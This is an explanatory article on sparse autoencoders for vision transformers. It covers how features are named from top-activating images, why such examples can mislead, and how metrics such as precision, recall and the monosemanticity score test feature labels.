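# Testing sparse autoencoder features in vision models: from example images to measured evidence

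## How a sparse autoencoder finds features in a vision model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger model as a sum of a few features, drawn from a stock of hundreds or thousands. Researchers first used SAEs on language models and then applied them to vision models, hoping that individual features would correspond to things a person can point to in a picture, such as a wheel, a stretch of sand or the striped belly of a bird. The features come without names, so a researcher usually names one by looking at the images that activate it most strongly and writing down what they have in common. This is quick and often persuasive, but a name is a claim about how the feature behaves on every image, and checking it takes labelled data, comparisons and experiments.

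### From an image to vectors

Vision SAEs mostly work on vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, already the usual architecture for language, to images almost unchanged. The model cuts an image into square patches and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix, which gives one vector (a list of numbers) per patch. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 196 patch vectors. In ViT-Base, one size of the model, each vector has 768 numbers. The model puts one extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence and adds a position embedding to every vector to preserve each patch's location. ViT-Base then passes the sequence through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between all the vectors, and a small network then transforms each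 vector separately. The last layer outputs the class token, which serves as a summary of the whole image, along with the 196 patch vectors.

CLIP and DINOv2, the two models that appear most often in this field, share this design but are trained differently. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its text and away from those of other texts. The comparison uses only one summary vector per image. *DINOv2* (2023) describes a model trained without text. A student network is trained to match the outputs of a teacher network, which is a running average of the student's past versions. One loss compares their class tokens on different crops of the same image. A second compares their vectors for patches hidden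 from the student, so the patch vectors are also trained directly.

An SAE can take either patch vectors or the class-token vector as input. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) trains on patch vectors, while *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses the class token. A patch-level feature fires at a particular place in the picture, whereas a class-token feature fires for the picture as a whole. Labels usually describe whole pictures, so patch-level results must be pooled before they can be compared with labels. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) does this by taking each feature's highest value across all patches.

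A patch vector can carry information about the whole image instead of its own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports that a few patch vectors of unusually large magnitude are much better than ordinary ones for predicting the image's class, and *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) describes the same behaviour on plain, uninformative regions. This also affects SAE features. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) shifted the crop of an image by a single patch and compared where each CLIP feature fired on the part that both crops shared. Some features stayed on the same content, while others moved elsewhere. A feature that highlights a patch of empty sky may therefore be responding to information about the whole scene.

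### Why single neurons are hard to read

Naming the model's own neurons would be simpler than using an SAE, but many are hard to name because they respond to unrelated things. The essay *Zoom In* describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. No subtle similarity between cats and cars explains these responses. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that they become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1.

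The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, adapted here to images, in which one neuron represents two properties. Stripes push the neuron's value to +1, and water pushes it to −1. A later layer can read stripes from the positive part and water from the negative part. This fails only when both occur together and cancel out. If each appears independently in 1% of images, that happens in one image in ten thousand, so the network saves a neuron and rarely makes an error.

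A neuron can also respond to several properties without superposition. The directions for two properties can be at right angles to each other but diagonal to the axes of two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both properties. In either case, the remedy is to look for directions in activation space instead of examining neurons one at a time. This approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis, under which an activation vector is roughly a sum of directions, each weighted by how strongly some property is present.

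### The equations

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers, and let $n$ be the dictionary size, the number of features in the SAE. In the version that Stevens and colleagues use, the SAE computes

$$h = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

$$z = \text{ReLU}(h)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The SAE first subtracts the same vector $b_{\text{dec}}$, which has $d$ learned numbers, from every input. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row of $d$ numbers for each of the $n$ features. Each entry of $h$ measures how well the remainder matches one row, shifted up or down by that feature's entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$, which has $n$ learned numbers. ReLU turns negative entries into zeros, which gives the sparse code $z$. A feature fires when its entry in $z$ is above zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column of $d$ numbers per feature,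 and this column is the feature's direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the firing features' directions, each scaled by its value in $z$, plus $b_{\text{dec}}$.

Training keeps the vision model fixed and adjusts the two matrices and the two bias vectors to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the values in $z$, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Without a limit on feature activity, an SAE with more features than dimensions could copy its input by using many features at once, and training would not encourage individual features to be meaningful. Stevens and colleagues gave their SAE 24,576 features, 32 times the model's 768 dimensions.

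This small example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Activation vectors have three numbers, and the SAE has four features: "striped belly" with direction (1, 0, 0), "yellow" with (0, 1, 0), "water" with (0, 0, 1) and "reeds" with (0.6, 0, 0.8). Four directions cannot all be at right angles to each other in three dimensions, so "reeds" overlaps with "striped belly" and "water". The encoder rows equal the directions, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.6). The input is the activation vector for an image patch from the belly of a yellow, striped bird.

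| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Activation vector $x$ | (1.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
| Subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ | (1.0, 0.5, −0.1) |
| Match with the four encoder rows | (1.0, 0.5, −0.1, 0.52) |
| Add $b_{\text{enc}}$ | (0.9, 0.4, −0.2, −0.08) |
| ReLU gives the sparse code $z$ | (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0) |
| Reconstruction $\hat{x}$ | (1.1, 0.5, 0.3) |

The squared error is 0.03. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the penalty adds 0.13, for a loss of 0.16. The patch contains no reeds, but "reeds" matches it slightly better than "yellow" does, only because the direction of "reeds" overlaps with that of "striped belly". The strongly negative bias on "reeds" keeps it from firing. The two features that do fire have activations 0.1 too low, a small example of the shrinkage that an L1 penalty tends to cause.

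### Other ways to keep the code sparse

Later designs mostly change how the SAE limits feature activity. A ReLU SAE relies on the L1 penalty, which reduces the number of features that fire but also shrinks their values. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of K entries per input across a batch, so a crowded patch can use more features than a plain one. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature, with a penalty on how many features fire. A Matryoshka SAE usually selects features as BatchTopK does, but trains nested dictionaries. The first group of features must reconstruct the input alone, the first two groups must do so together, and so on.

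The choice affects what we can infer from an inactive feature. In the toy case, a TopK SAE with K set to 1 would keep "striped belly" and drop "yellow", even though the patch is just as yellow. In practice, SAEs keep more features, but still only a small fraction. Ro and colleagues allow an average of 30 active features per patch, which is about one in 800 of the SAE's features for their smallest CLIP model.

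There is some evidence that an SAE can separate features that a single neuron mixes. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) examined a neuron known to respond to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third feature for both. Under a stronger L1 penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew, so the features depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents this as an example, not a systematic survey. Chiaburu and colleagues caution more generally that a dictionary can be large, sparse and made of nearly perpendicular directions without any of those directions matching a human concept.

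### How a feature gets its name

Training produces features with numbers but no names, because the loss doesn't refer to concepts such as stripes or birds. To name feature 4,071, for example, a researcher runs a large set of images through the vision model and the SAE, sorts them by how strongly the feature activates, and inspects the first few, called its top-activating images. Researchers often highlight the patches where the feature activates. If the images all show birds with striped bellies, the researcher names the feature "striped belly".

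Stevens and colleagues also start from an image and look for the features in it. A user marks some patches, and the software adds up their sparse codes, picks the features with the largest totals, and displays the images that activate those features most. Using the wing of a blue jay, they found a "blue feathers" feature, which they then suppressed to see whether the model's prediction changed.

A feature's top images can change depending on how the images are ranked. Ranking them by their single strongest patch favours small, intense details, while ranking by the average over patches, as Chiaburu and colleagues do when they generate explanations, favours whatever covers much of the picture.

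### Precision, recall and F1

Labels allow a more exact description of a feature. An attribute is a property that people have labelled in images, such as a striped belly. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labelled bird photographs show a striped belly, and that a feature fires on 40 of the 1,000, 30 of them with a striped belly. The feature then has 30 true positives (TP), 10 false positives (FP) and 20 false negatives (FN).

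$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{30}{40} = 0.75 \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{30}{50} = 0.60$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} \approx 0.67$$

Precision ($P$) is the share of images that show the attribute among those on which the feature fires. Recall ($R$) is the share of images with the attribute on which the feature fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. Because only 50 of the 1,000 photographs show the attribute, a feature that fires on all 1,000 has perfect recall but an F1 below 0.10. Accuracy would be a poor guide here, since a feature that never fires would be 95% accurate.

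These figures depend on what counts as firing. Klotz and colleagues include any value above zero, so a faint response has the same weight as a strong one. They chose this rule so that a feature would score lower if it meant one thing at low values and another at high values.

A vision model may represent an attribute even if one SAE feature scores low for it, because an SAE can divide concepts differently from the people who wrote the labels. In feature splitting, several features represent parts of one concept, as when "striped belly" becomes a feature for the stripe pattern and another for the belly region. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on certain cases because a more specific feature covers them. In feature composition, concepts that often occur together merge into a single feature. Training for sparsity encourages some of this, since it favors representing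 a frequent combination with one active feature instead of two. The SAE's design also matters. Shi and colleagues report that on the language model Gemma-2-2B, a Matryoshka SAE reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 in a test using the first letters of words, though reconstruction was slightly worse.

### Four claims in one label

A researcher who labels a row of pictures "striped belly" may be making as many as four claims. The most obvious is that the feature fires when a striped belly is present, and recall measures how often it does. The label also suggests that the feature doesn't fire otherwise. In the example above, it fires on only 10 of the 950 photographs without a striped belly, about 1%, but those 10 make up a quarter of all its firings, so its precision is 75%.

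Even high precision and recall cannot establish that the model's output depends on the feature, though many readers will take the label to mean that it does, for instance that CLIP uses the feature to tell one species from another. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input can be read even from networks with random, untrained weights, so a property can be present in the activations without being used in the computation. Testing whether the output depends on the feature requires changing the feature and observing the output.

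The last claim is that the feature would be found again in another training run. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed may produce a different dictionary. A feature that picks out striped bellies well in one SAE might therefore have no close counterpart in another. Shi and colleagues treat recovering a direction as a separate level of evidence from being able to read a property or influence behaviour through it.

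## What hand-picked example images show and leave out

Stevens and colleagues rely heavily on example images in their 2025 paper. They trained SAEs on layer 11 activations from 12-layer CLIP and DINOv2 models processing ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes. They then looked for features with a recognisable theme and edited some of them to see whether predictions changed. The examples are clear, and one casts doubt on a feature name that had seemed right, but none shows how often a feature is correct.

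### "Brazil" and "crash"

One CLIP feature fires on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach. It does not fire on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag, so it is more specific than "South America". A similar feature for Germany fires on the Brandenburg Gate but not on the Belgian flag, and one for the United States fires on a portrait of George Washington but not on one of a French king. Another CLIP feature fires on car accidents, plane crashes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal in general. Stevens and colleagues interpret it as a feature for accidents or crashes in any style of picture.

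They looked for counterparts in DINOv2 but found no convincing ones. The feature closest to "crash" fired on only some of the test pictures, and the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly did not show crashes. They also found no DINOv2 features for particular countries. They concluded from these results that training with text gives CLIP cultural and abstract concepts that purely visual training does not produce.

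That conclusion needs more evidence than the examples provide. A few pictures can show that CLIP has a feature that responds to Brazilian scenes, but showing that DINOv2 has none would require searching all 24,576 features. Even a complete search could miss the concept if the SAE had split it among several features. CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on different images, so CLIP's training on text is not the only possible cause of a difference.

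### Suppressing "blue feathers" and "sand"

Stevens and colleagues also test names by experiment. They pass an activation vector $x$ through the SAE and record the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$. They then change one or more values in the sparse code, decode it, and add the error back. They compare the output of the classifier, or other task model, before and after the change. They add the error back because an SAE never reconstructs its input perfectly, and the lost information could itself change the output.

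When the experimenter changes only feature $k$, from $z_k$ to $z'_k$, everything else cancels out:

$$x' = x + (z'_k - z_k)\,w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the feature's direction. In the toy example of the striped yellow bird, suppressing "striped belly" changes its value from 0.9 to 0, which moves the activation vector from (1.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.2). Some of the stripe signal remains because shrinkage had made the feature's value 0.1 too low.

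For the bird experiments, Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's class token to tell apart the 200 species in CUB-2011, a set of labelled bird photographs, and it reached 79.9% accuracy. In the blue jay example, where they had picked out the wing by hand, suppressing "blue feathers" changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Three more examples follow the same pattern. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, suppressing a feature for black necklace markings changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, and suppressing "red feathers" changed it from purple finch to field sparrow.

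These results are stronger evidence than a row of top-activating images because they show that the classifier's output on those photographs depends on the edited direction. They give weaker support for the feature's name, since a classifier of 200 bird species that loses part of the evidence for "blue jay" is likely to choose a similar bird next, whether or not the feature represents blueness. One could test how much of the change is due to blueness by suppressing other features active in the same photograph by a similar amount and comparing the predicted species. The paper does not report this comparison.

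The second set of experiments uses semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every part of an image. Stevens and colleagues trained a linear layer on DINOv2's patch vectors to predict the classes of ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with labelled regions. They selected the sandy patches of a beach picture, found a "sand" feature, and suppressed it in every patch of the image. The model then labelled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" or "water", while its labels for the rest of the picture stayed much the same. This demonstration is better controlled than the blue jay one because the parts of the image without sand serve as a comparison. Edits can also reveal a feature's scope, as when suppressing a "car" feature in a street scene made a van disappear from the labels as well.

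How often such edits work across many images is a separate measurement. The demonstrations establish that they can work.

### From "reliably" to "qualitative, falsifiable"

In the abstract of their paper's first version, Stevens and colleagues state that SAEs can "reliably identify and manipulate interpretable visual features", and their project page uses nearly the same words. They are more cautious in the paper's conclusion, where they acknowledge that finding features to manipulate still takes manual exploration. A later version, retitled *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, describes the demonstrations in its abstract as "qualitative, falsifiable".

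The later wording fits the evidence better. Reliability is a rate, so measuring it requires counts of successes and attempts, and the paper gives neither. "Falsifiable" is fair because each named feature comes with a prediction that somebody could check on new images. The software that accompanies the paper, *saev*, leaves this checking to the user. According to its guide, the software records activations, trains the SAE and displays the features, and the user then proposes patterns, builds datasets to test them, and confirms or rejects each one.

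Some of the same researchers later scored SAE features against the region labels of ADE20K and ten labelled body parts of fish (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*). These scores made it possible to compare what the top examples suggest with how well features match a class overall.

### The lamps

The most useful example in the 2025 paper is a failed candidate for a DINOv2 counterpart to "Brazil". Stevens and colleagues found a feature that fired on their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. They concluded that the feature does not reliably detect Brazilian symbols.

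The two checks tested the same feature on different images. Someone who saw only the Brazilian pictures might have named it "Brazil", and someone who saw only ImageNet would probably have named it "lamp". Top-activating images are the best matches in a particular collection, and ImageNet's classes are mostly objects and animals. If a concept is rare in the collection, the top-activating images may show other things, even for a feature that detects the concept well.

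Features from both models also need the same check. Stevens and colleagues show the strongest ImageNet images for the DINOv2 candidate but not for CLIP's "Brazil" feature, which may well pass this harder test.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had already described this problem in a language model. The researchers examined individual neurons and combinations of neurons in BERT, and for each one they collected the most strongly activating sentences from four text collections: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and a corpus of books. The top sentences from one collection often shared an obvious theme, but the same neuron's top sentences from another collection often shared a different theme or none. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion and attributed it partly to each collection covering only a narrow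 slice of English. They recommended testing any proposed meaning on several datasets. The lamps are a single case of the same effect in a vision model.

### What the selection leaves out

Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs with several learning rates and sparsity penalties and chose between them by inspecting their features. They then explored those features by hand and published the ones that made a point. This is acceptable in exploratory work, but "blue feathers" and "crash" don't show whether half of the other 24,000 or so features are as clear, or only one in a hundred.

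Random sampling avoids the selection bias of hand-picked examples. In an early example, *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) describes applying each feature to a standard template picture to generate an "icon" of its effect. A human rated 200 randomly sampled icons and judged that 88% clearly displayed the effect. Because the sample was random, this figure estimates the rate across the whole set of features, which a hand-picked gallery cannot do. However, it measures only whether an edit has a recognisable effect, not how often the feature fires correctly on photographs.

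The images for each feature are also selected, since sorting by activation puts the clearest cases first. A feature for striped bellies might fire strongly on stripes and weakly on fences, wicker and ploughed fields. The weak activations still contribute to the reconstruction, but those images never appear in the first row. Striped bellies on which the feature fails to fire don't appear there either, because their activation is zero. The top images therefore give little information about the feature's precision and none about its recall.

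The highlighted patches can mislead too. Patch vectors can carry information from elsewhere in the image, so a patch where the feature fires strongly need not be what made it fire. In insertion tests on SAEs trained on CLIP, *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) adds patches of the original image to a blank one, one by one, and measures how quickly the feature's activation recovers. It recovered considerably faster when patches were added in the order given by an attribution method, which estimates each patch's influence on the feature, than when the patches where the feature fired most strongly were added first.

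### Sixteen correct images and a precision of 12%

The images that activate a feature most strongly can be unrepresentative of all the images it fires on. Suppose a collection of 50,000 images includes 1,000 that show some concept, and a feature fires on 5,000 images, of which 600 show the concept. Its precision is 600/5,000, or 12%, its recall is 600/1,000, or 60%, and its F1 is 0.20. If the correct firings are concentrated among the strongest activations, as they often would be, the top images could all show the concept even though 88% of the images the feature fires on do not.

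| Firings, from strongest to weakest | Images | With the concept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Next 900 | 900 | 300 | 33% |
| Last 4,000 | 4,000 | 205 | 5% |
| All firings | 5,000 | 600 | 12% |

All sixteen of the strongest images could easily show the concept. But they make up about 0.3% of the firings, and a researcher who looked only at them would not see the 4,400 false positives or the 400 missed images. A firing still makes the concept six times as likely, since the concept appears in 2% of the collection and in 12% of the firings. However, a researcher who treated every firing as a detection would be wrong seven times out of eight.

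Raising the threshold so that only the 100 strongest activations count as firings increases precision to 95% but lowers recall to 9.5%. A name based on the top row is accurate for this stricter detector, but the detector finds fewer than one in ten of the images it should.

Sixteen correct images leave considerable doubt even about other images on which the feature fires about as strongly. If the feature is wrong on 17% of such images, a random sample of sixteen has a $0.83^{16}$, or about 5%, chance of containing no errors. Seeing no errors therefore doesn't rule out a 17% error rate at the usual 5% threshold. Published figures often show fewer than sixteen images. Stevens and colleagues show two ImageNet images for "crash", and by the same calculation, two correct images are compatible with an error rate of about 78%.

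### How well the top images predict the rest

There is evidence from real SAEs that a feature can have clean top examples and still match a class poorly overall. Beattie and colleagues compared an SAE with k-means, an older method that sorts patch vectors into clusters. They used 16,384 clusters and treated each one as a feature. For every feature, they measured purity, the share of its sixteen highest-scoring patches that had the same ADE20K label. They also found the best feature for each class and computed its average precision, which summarises precision over the whole ranking of patches instead of only the top.

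| Method | Purity of the top 16 patches | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.795 | 0.031 |
| SAE | 0.748 | 0.224 |

K-means looks slightly better when judged by its top sixteen patches, but it is far worse over the whole ranking, and its best cluster for "person" fires on roads. One likely reason is that a small cluster can be very pure while covering only a small part of a class. The two columns measure different things, since purity describes features and average precision describes classes. Still, a researcher who chose between the methods by looking at top patches would have picked the worse one for finding ADE20K's classes.

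In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much a feature's top images reveal about it. They used SAEs trained on two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and four datasets: two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet. For each of the eight combinations, they sampled 1,000 features and chose five pairs of images per feature. The images in each pair were similar overall, but one activated the feature much more than the other. They then gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, the feature's top images with the active regions marked and asked it to pick the image in each pair with the higher activation. It was right 61% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

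Adding images with low activation raised accuracy in all eight combinations, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. The gain was smallest on ImageNet, where broad categories make the choice easier, and mostly larger on birds and cars. A feature's top images can fit several interpretations. Gu and colleagues describe a feature whose top images show birds with pale tail feathers, but these images could also fit a feature for the tail's pose, its prominence or a bird in flight. Editing the feature brightened the tail towards white, which favours the colour interpretation. They also show pairs of features that fire on nearly the same images and regions but have different effects when edited, where one controls whether a pattern is present and the other controls how dense it is.

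The judge was a model, so these percentages may not hold for people. They also depend on how the active regions are marked. In a smaller test with 200 features, accuracy was 70.6% with a coloured overlay and 67.0% with outlines around the same patches.

### What people learn from examples

Before SAEs became common in vision research, early studies with human observers found example images more helpful than synthetic ones. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested units of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They chose correctly 92% of the time with natural photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. With only one reference image, accuracy was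 73% for natural photographs and 65% for synthetic images.

So people do learn something from top examples, and they learn more from photographs than from synthetic images. But the task favoured top examples, because one of the two new photographs activated the unit very strongly and the other hardly at all. Participants could do well without knowing anything about images that activate the unit moderately. A unit could score highly on this task and still have a precision of 12%, like the invented feature above.

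*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the method to nine models and 767 units, collecting more than 130,000 responses. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which was almost a decade old. Accuracy fell when the experimenters chose new photographs with less extreme activations, as one would expect if the top images describe a unit's strongest activations better than its ordinary ones.

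These studies used the networks' own units, so their percentages do not carry over to SAE features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, designed two human tests for SAE features from six vision transformers. Observers predict where a feature will fire in a new image in one test, and describe what the feature represents in the other. Separating the tasks is sensible because a person may recognise a pattern without being able to name it, or may give it a fluent name that is little help in predicting where the feature will fire. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, similarly argue that qualitative inspection of automatically generated descriptions does not measure whether they are faithful to the feature.

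### The case for looking

Example images are still needed. A labelled dataset can only test for attributes that somebody thought to label, and no one is likely to have made a label for "crash in any visual style" before seeing the feature. Examples suggest hypotheses that labels can then test. They can also refute a hypothesis with little work, since one clear set of counterexamples, such as the lamps, is enough to refute the claim that a feature responds only to Brazil.

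Beattie and colleagues combined measurement with visual inspection to study pairs of *Heliconius* butterflies. The members of each pair are subspecies of two different species that have evolved to look almost identical. The researchers ranked SAE features by how well each one separated the two subspecies, using only the subspecies labels, and a specialist then inspected the five highest-ranked features for each pair. Between 60% and 100% of them corresponded to traits biologists already use to tell the butterflies apart. For a feature that responds to the shape of the rays on the hindwing, the top-ranked image labelled *Heliconius melpomene* was actually of *Heliconius erato*. A score computed from the labels alone would have counted that image against the feature.

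## Scores computed without labels, and whether they agree

Nobody can inspect the full range of activations for 24,576 features, and few image collections have labels for the attributes those features might represent. Researchers therefore often rely on scores computed from unlabelled images. The oldest scores measure how well the SAE does the task it was trained on. Newer ones are meant to capture meaning, either by measuring how similar a feature's images are or by testing whether a language model can predict the feature's activations from a written description.

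### Reconstruction and sparsity

Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as $R^2$, which compares the SAE's squared error with the error from guessing the average activation vector $\bar{x}$ every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average. The usual measure of sparsity is $L_0$, the average number of features that fire per input.

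Both numbers are useful. If $R^2$ is low, the features leave out much of the model's activity, so even perfect names for them would describe only part of it. If $L_0$ is high, the explanation of a single image is a very long list. But the formulas contain only activation vectors and counts, and nothing about what the images show.

In an extreme case, a TopK SAE has K set to 1 and one feature for every training vector, pointing from $b_{\text{dec}}$ towards that vector. Each training vector then activates only its own feature. On the training data, $R^2$ and $L_0$ are both 1, the best possible values. But the dictionary is just a list of the training images, with no feature for stripes, birds or anything else that images share.

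In practice, the two measures trade off against each other. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), trained Matryoshka SAEs on the last layer of a large CLIP model. $R^2$ rose from 31.3% when one feature could fire per image to 74.9% with fifty. They chose twenty, which gave an $R^2$ of 66.8%. They could not tell from either measure which setting gave features that people would find easier to name, so they designed a separate score for that.

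### Building the monosemanticity score

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one thing. Pach and colleagues approximate this by measuring the similarity between the images that activate the feature.

To calculate the monosemanticity score (MS), they first pass $N$ images through a separate image model $E$, usually DINOv2. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle:

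$$s_{nm} = \frac{E(x_n) \cdot E(x_m)}{\lVert E(x_n)\rVert \, \lVert E(x_m)\rVert}$$

They then rescale the feature's activations $a_n$ so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde{a}_n = \frac{a_n - \min a}{\max a - \min a}$$

Each pair of images gets the weight $r_{nm} = \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m$, which is large only if both images activate the feature strongly. The score is the weighted average of the similarities over all pairs of different images:

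$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} r_{nm}\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} r_{nm}}$$

Weighting every image avoids having to choose a fixed number of top-activating images, which would suit some features better than others.

In an invented example with four images, a feature has rescaled activations of 1.0 and 0.8 on two striped birds, 0.5 on a wicker fence and 0 on a car.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
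|---|---|---|---|
| Bird 1 and bird 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Bird 1 and fence | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Bird 2 and fence | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Any pair with the car | 0 | any | 0 |
| Total | 1.70 | | 0.85 |

The score is 0.85/1.70, or 0.50. Without the fence it would be 0.90.

### Two formulas for one score

The formula above comes from the version in the conference proceedings. The third preprint version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) has a different one, which divides by the number of ordered pairs whatever their weights:

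$$\text{MS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n \neq m} r_{nm}\, s_{nm}$$

In the example, the second formula gives 1.70/12, or 0.14, while the first gives 0.50. Adding six images on which the feature does not fire leaves the first score at 0.50 but lowers the second to 1.70/90, or 0.02. A feature that fires fully on 10 of 1,000 images could score at most $(10 \times 9)/(1{,}000 \times 999)$, about 0.00009, under the second formula, even if the ten images were identical.

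The preprint reports scores of up to 1.00 for SAEs in which about twenty features fire per image, but its formula could not produce these scores. The proceedings version has the same table of highest scores, so it seems to have corrected the printed formula but not the results. ExplainableML's repository for the paper includes scores for a thousand pairs of features and each feature's activations on 50,000 images, so others can check the calculation.

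The discrepancy has already affected later work. Chiaburu and colleagues divide by the number of pairs, as in the preprint. They report average scores between 0.0004 and 0.106 for their own SAEs and describe these as much lower than the range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 they take from Pach and colleagues. The two sets of scores are on different scales, so comparing them cannot show which SAEs are better.

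### Highest scores and typical scores

The main table in Pach and colleagues' paper gives the score of the single best feature in each SAE. The appendix to the preprint also gives averages and lowest scores. These are the figures for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer, whose vectors have 768 numbers:

| Dictionary size | Highest MS | Average MS | Lowest MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
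| 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

The highest score mostly rises with dictionary size, but the average peaks at 3,072 features and then falls. The best of 49,152 features is likely to score higher than the best of 768 because there are more of them. Each feature also fires on fewer images, on average, in a larger dictionary. With about twenty features active per image, a feature in the smallest SAE fires on an average of roughly 1,300 of the 50,000 test images, and one in the largest on about 23. Some will fire on far fewer. If a feature fires on only two images, its MS is the similarity of that pair, so two near-duplicates are enough for a score close to 1. The lowest scores fall as the dictionary grows, which also suggests that some scores are computed from very few pairs.

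The comparison with CLIP's own neurons also needs care. The neurons score 0.01 on average and barely differ from one another, whereas about 90% of the features in an SAE of the same size score higher. But a neuron takes both positive and negative values, so rescaling puts an image with a value near zero around the middle of the range, and a pair of such images gets a weight of about 0.25. The 50,000 images form more than a billion pairs and the top sixteen form only 120, so a neuron's score is close to the average similarity of any two ImageNet pictures and would stay low even if its top images were all alike. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most images, so pairs that include those images don't affect its score.

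Scores also depend on $E$, the model used to measure similarity. When $E$ is a smaller CLIP model instead of DINOv2, the average MS rises from 0.01 to 0.48 for the original neurons and from 0.23 to 0.62 for the SAE with 3,072 features. An MS of 0.5 would therefore be high with DINOv2 but unremarkable with the smaller CLIP model.

### What 71 people judged

Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In each of 1,000 questions, participants compared the sixteen top-activating images of one feature or neuron with those of another and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three of the 71 participants answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

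In the preprint's main text, people chose the set with the higher MS in 79.0% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate rose from 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The proceedings version instead gives 82.8%, 56.6% and 100.0%, which match the detailed table in the preprint's appendix.

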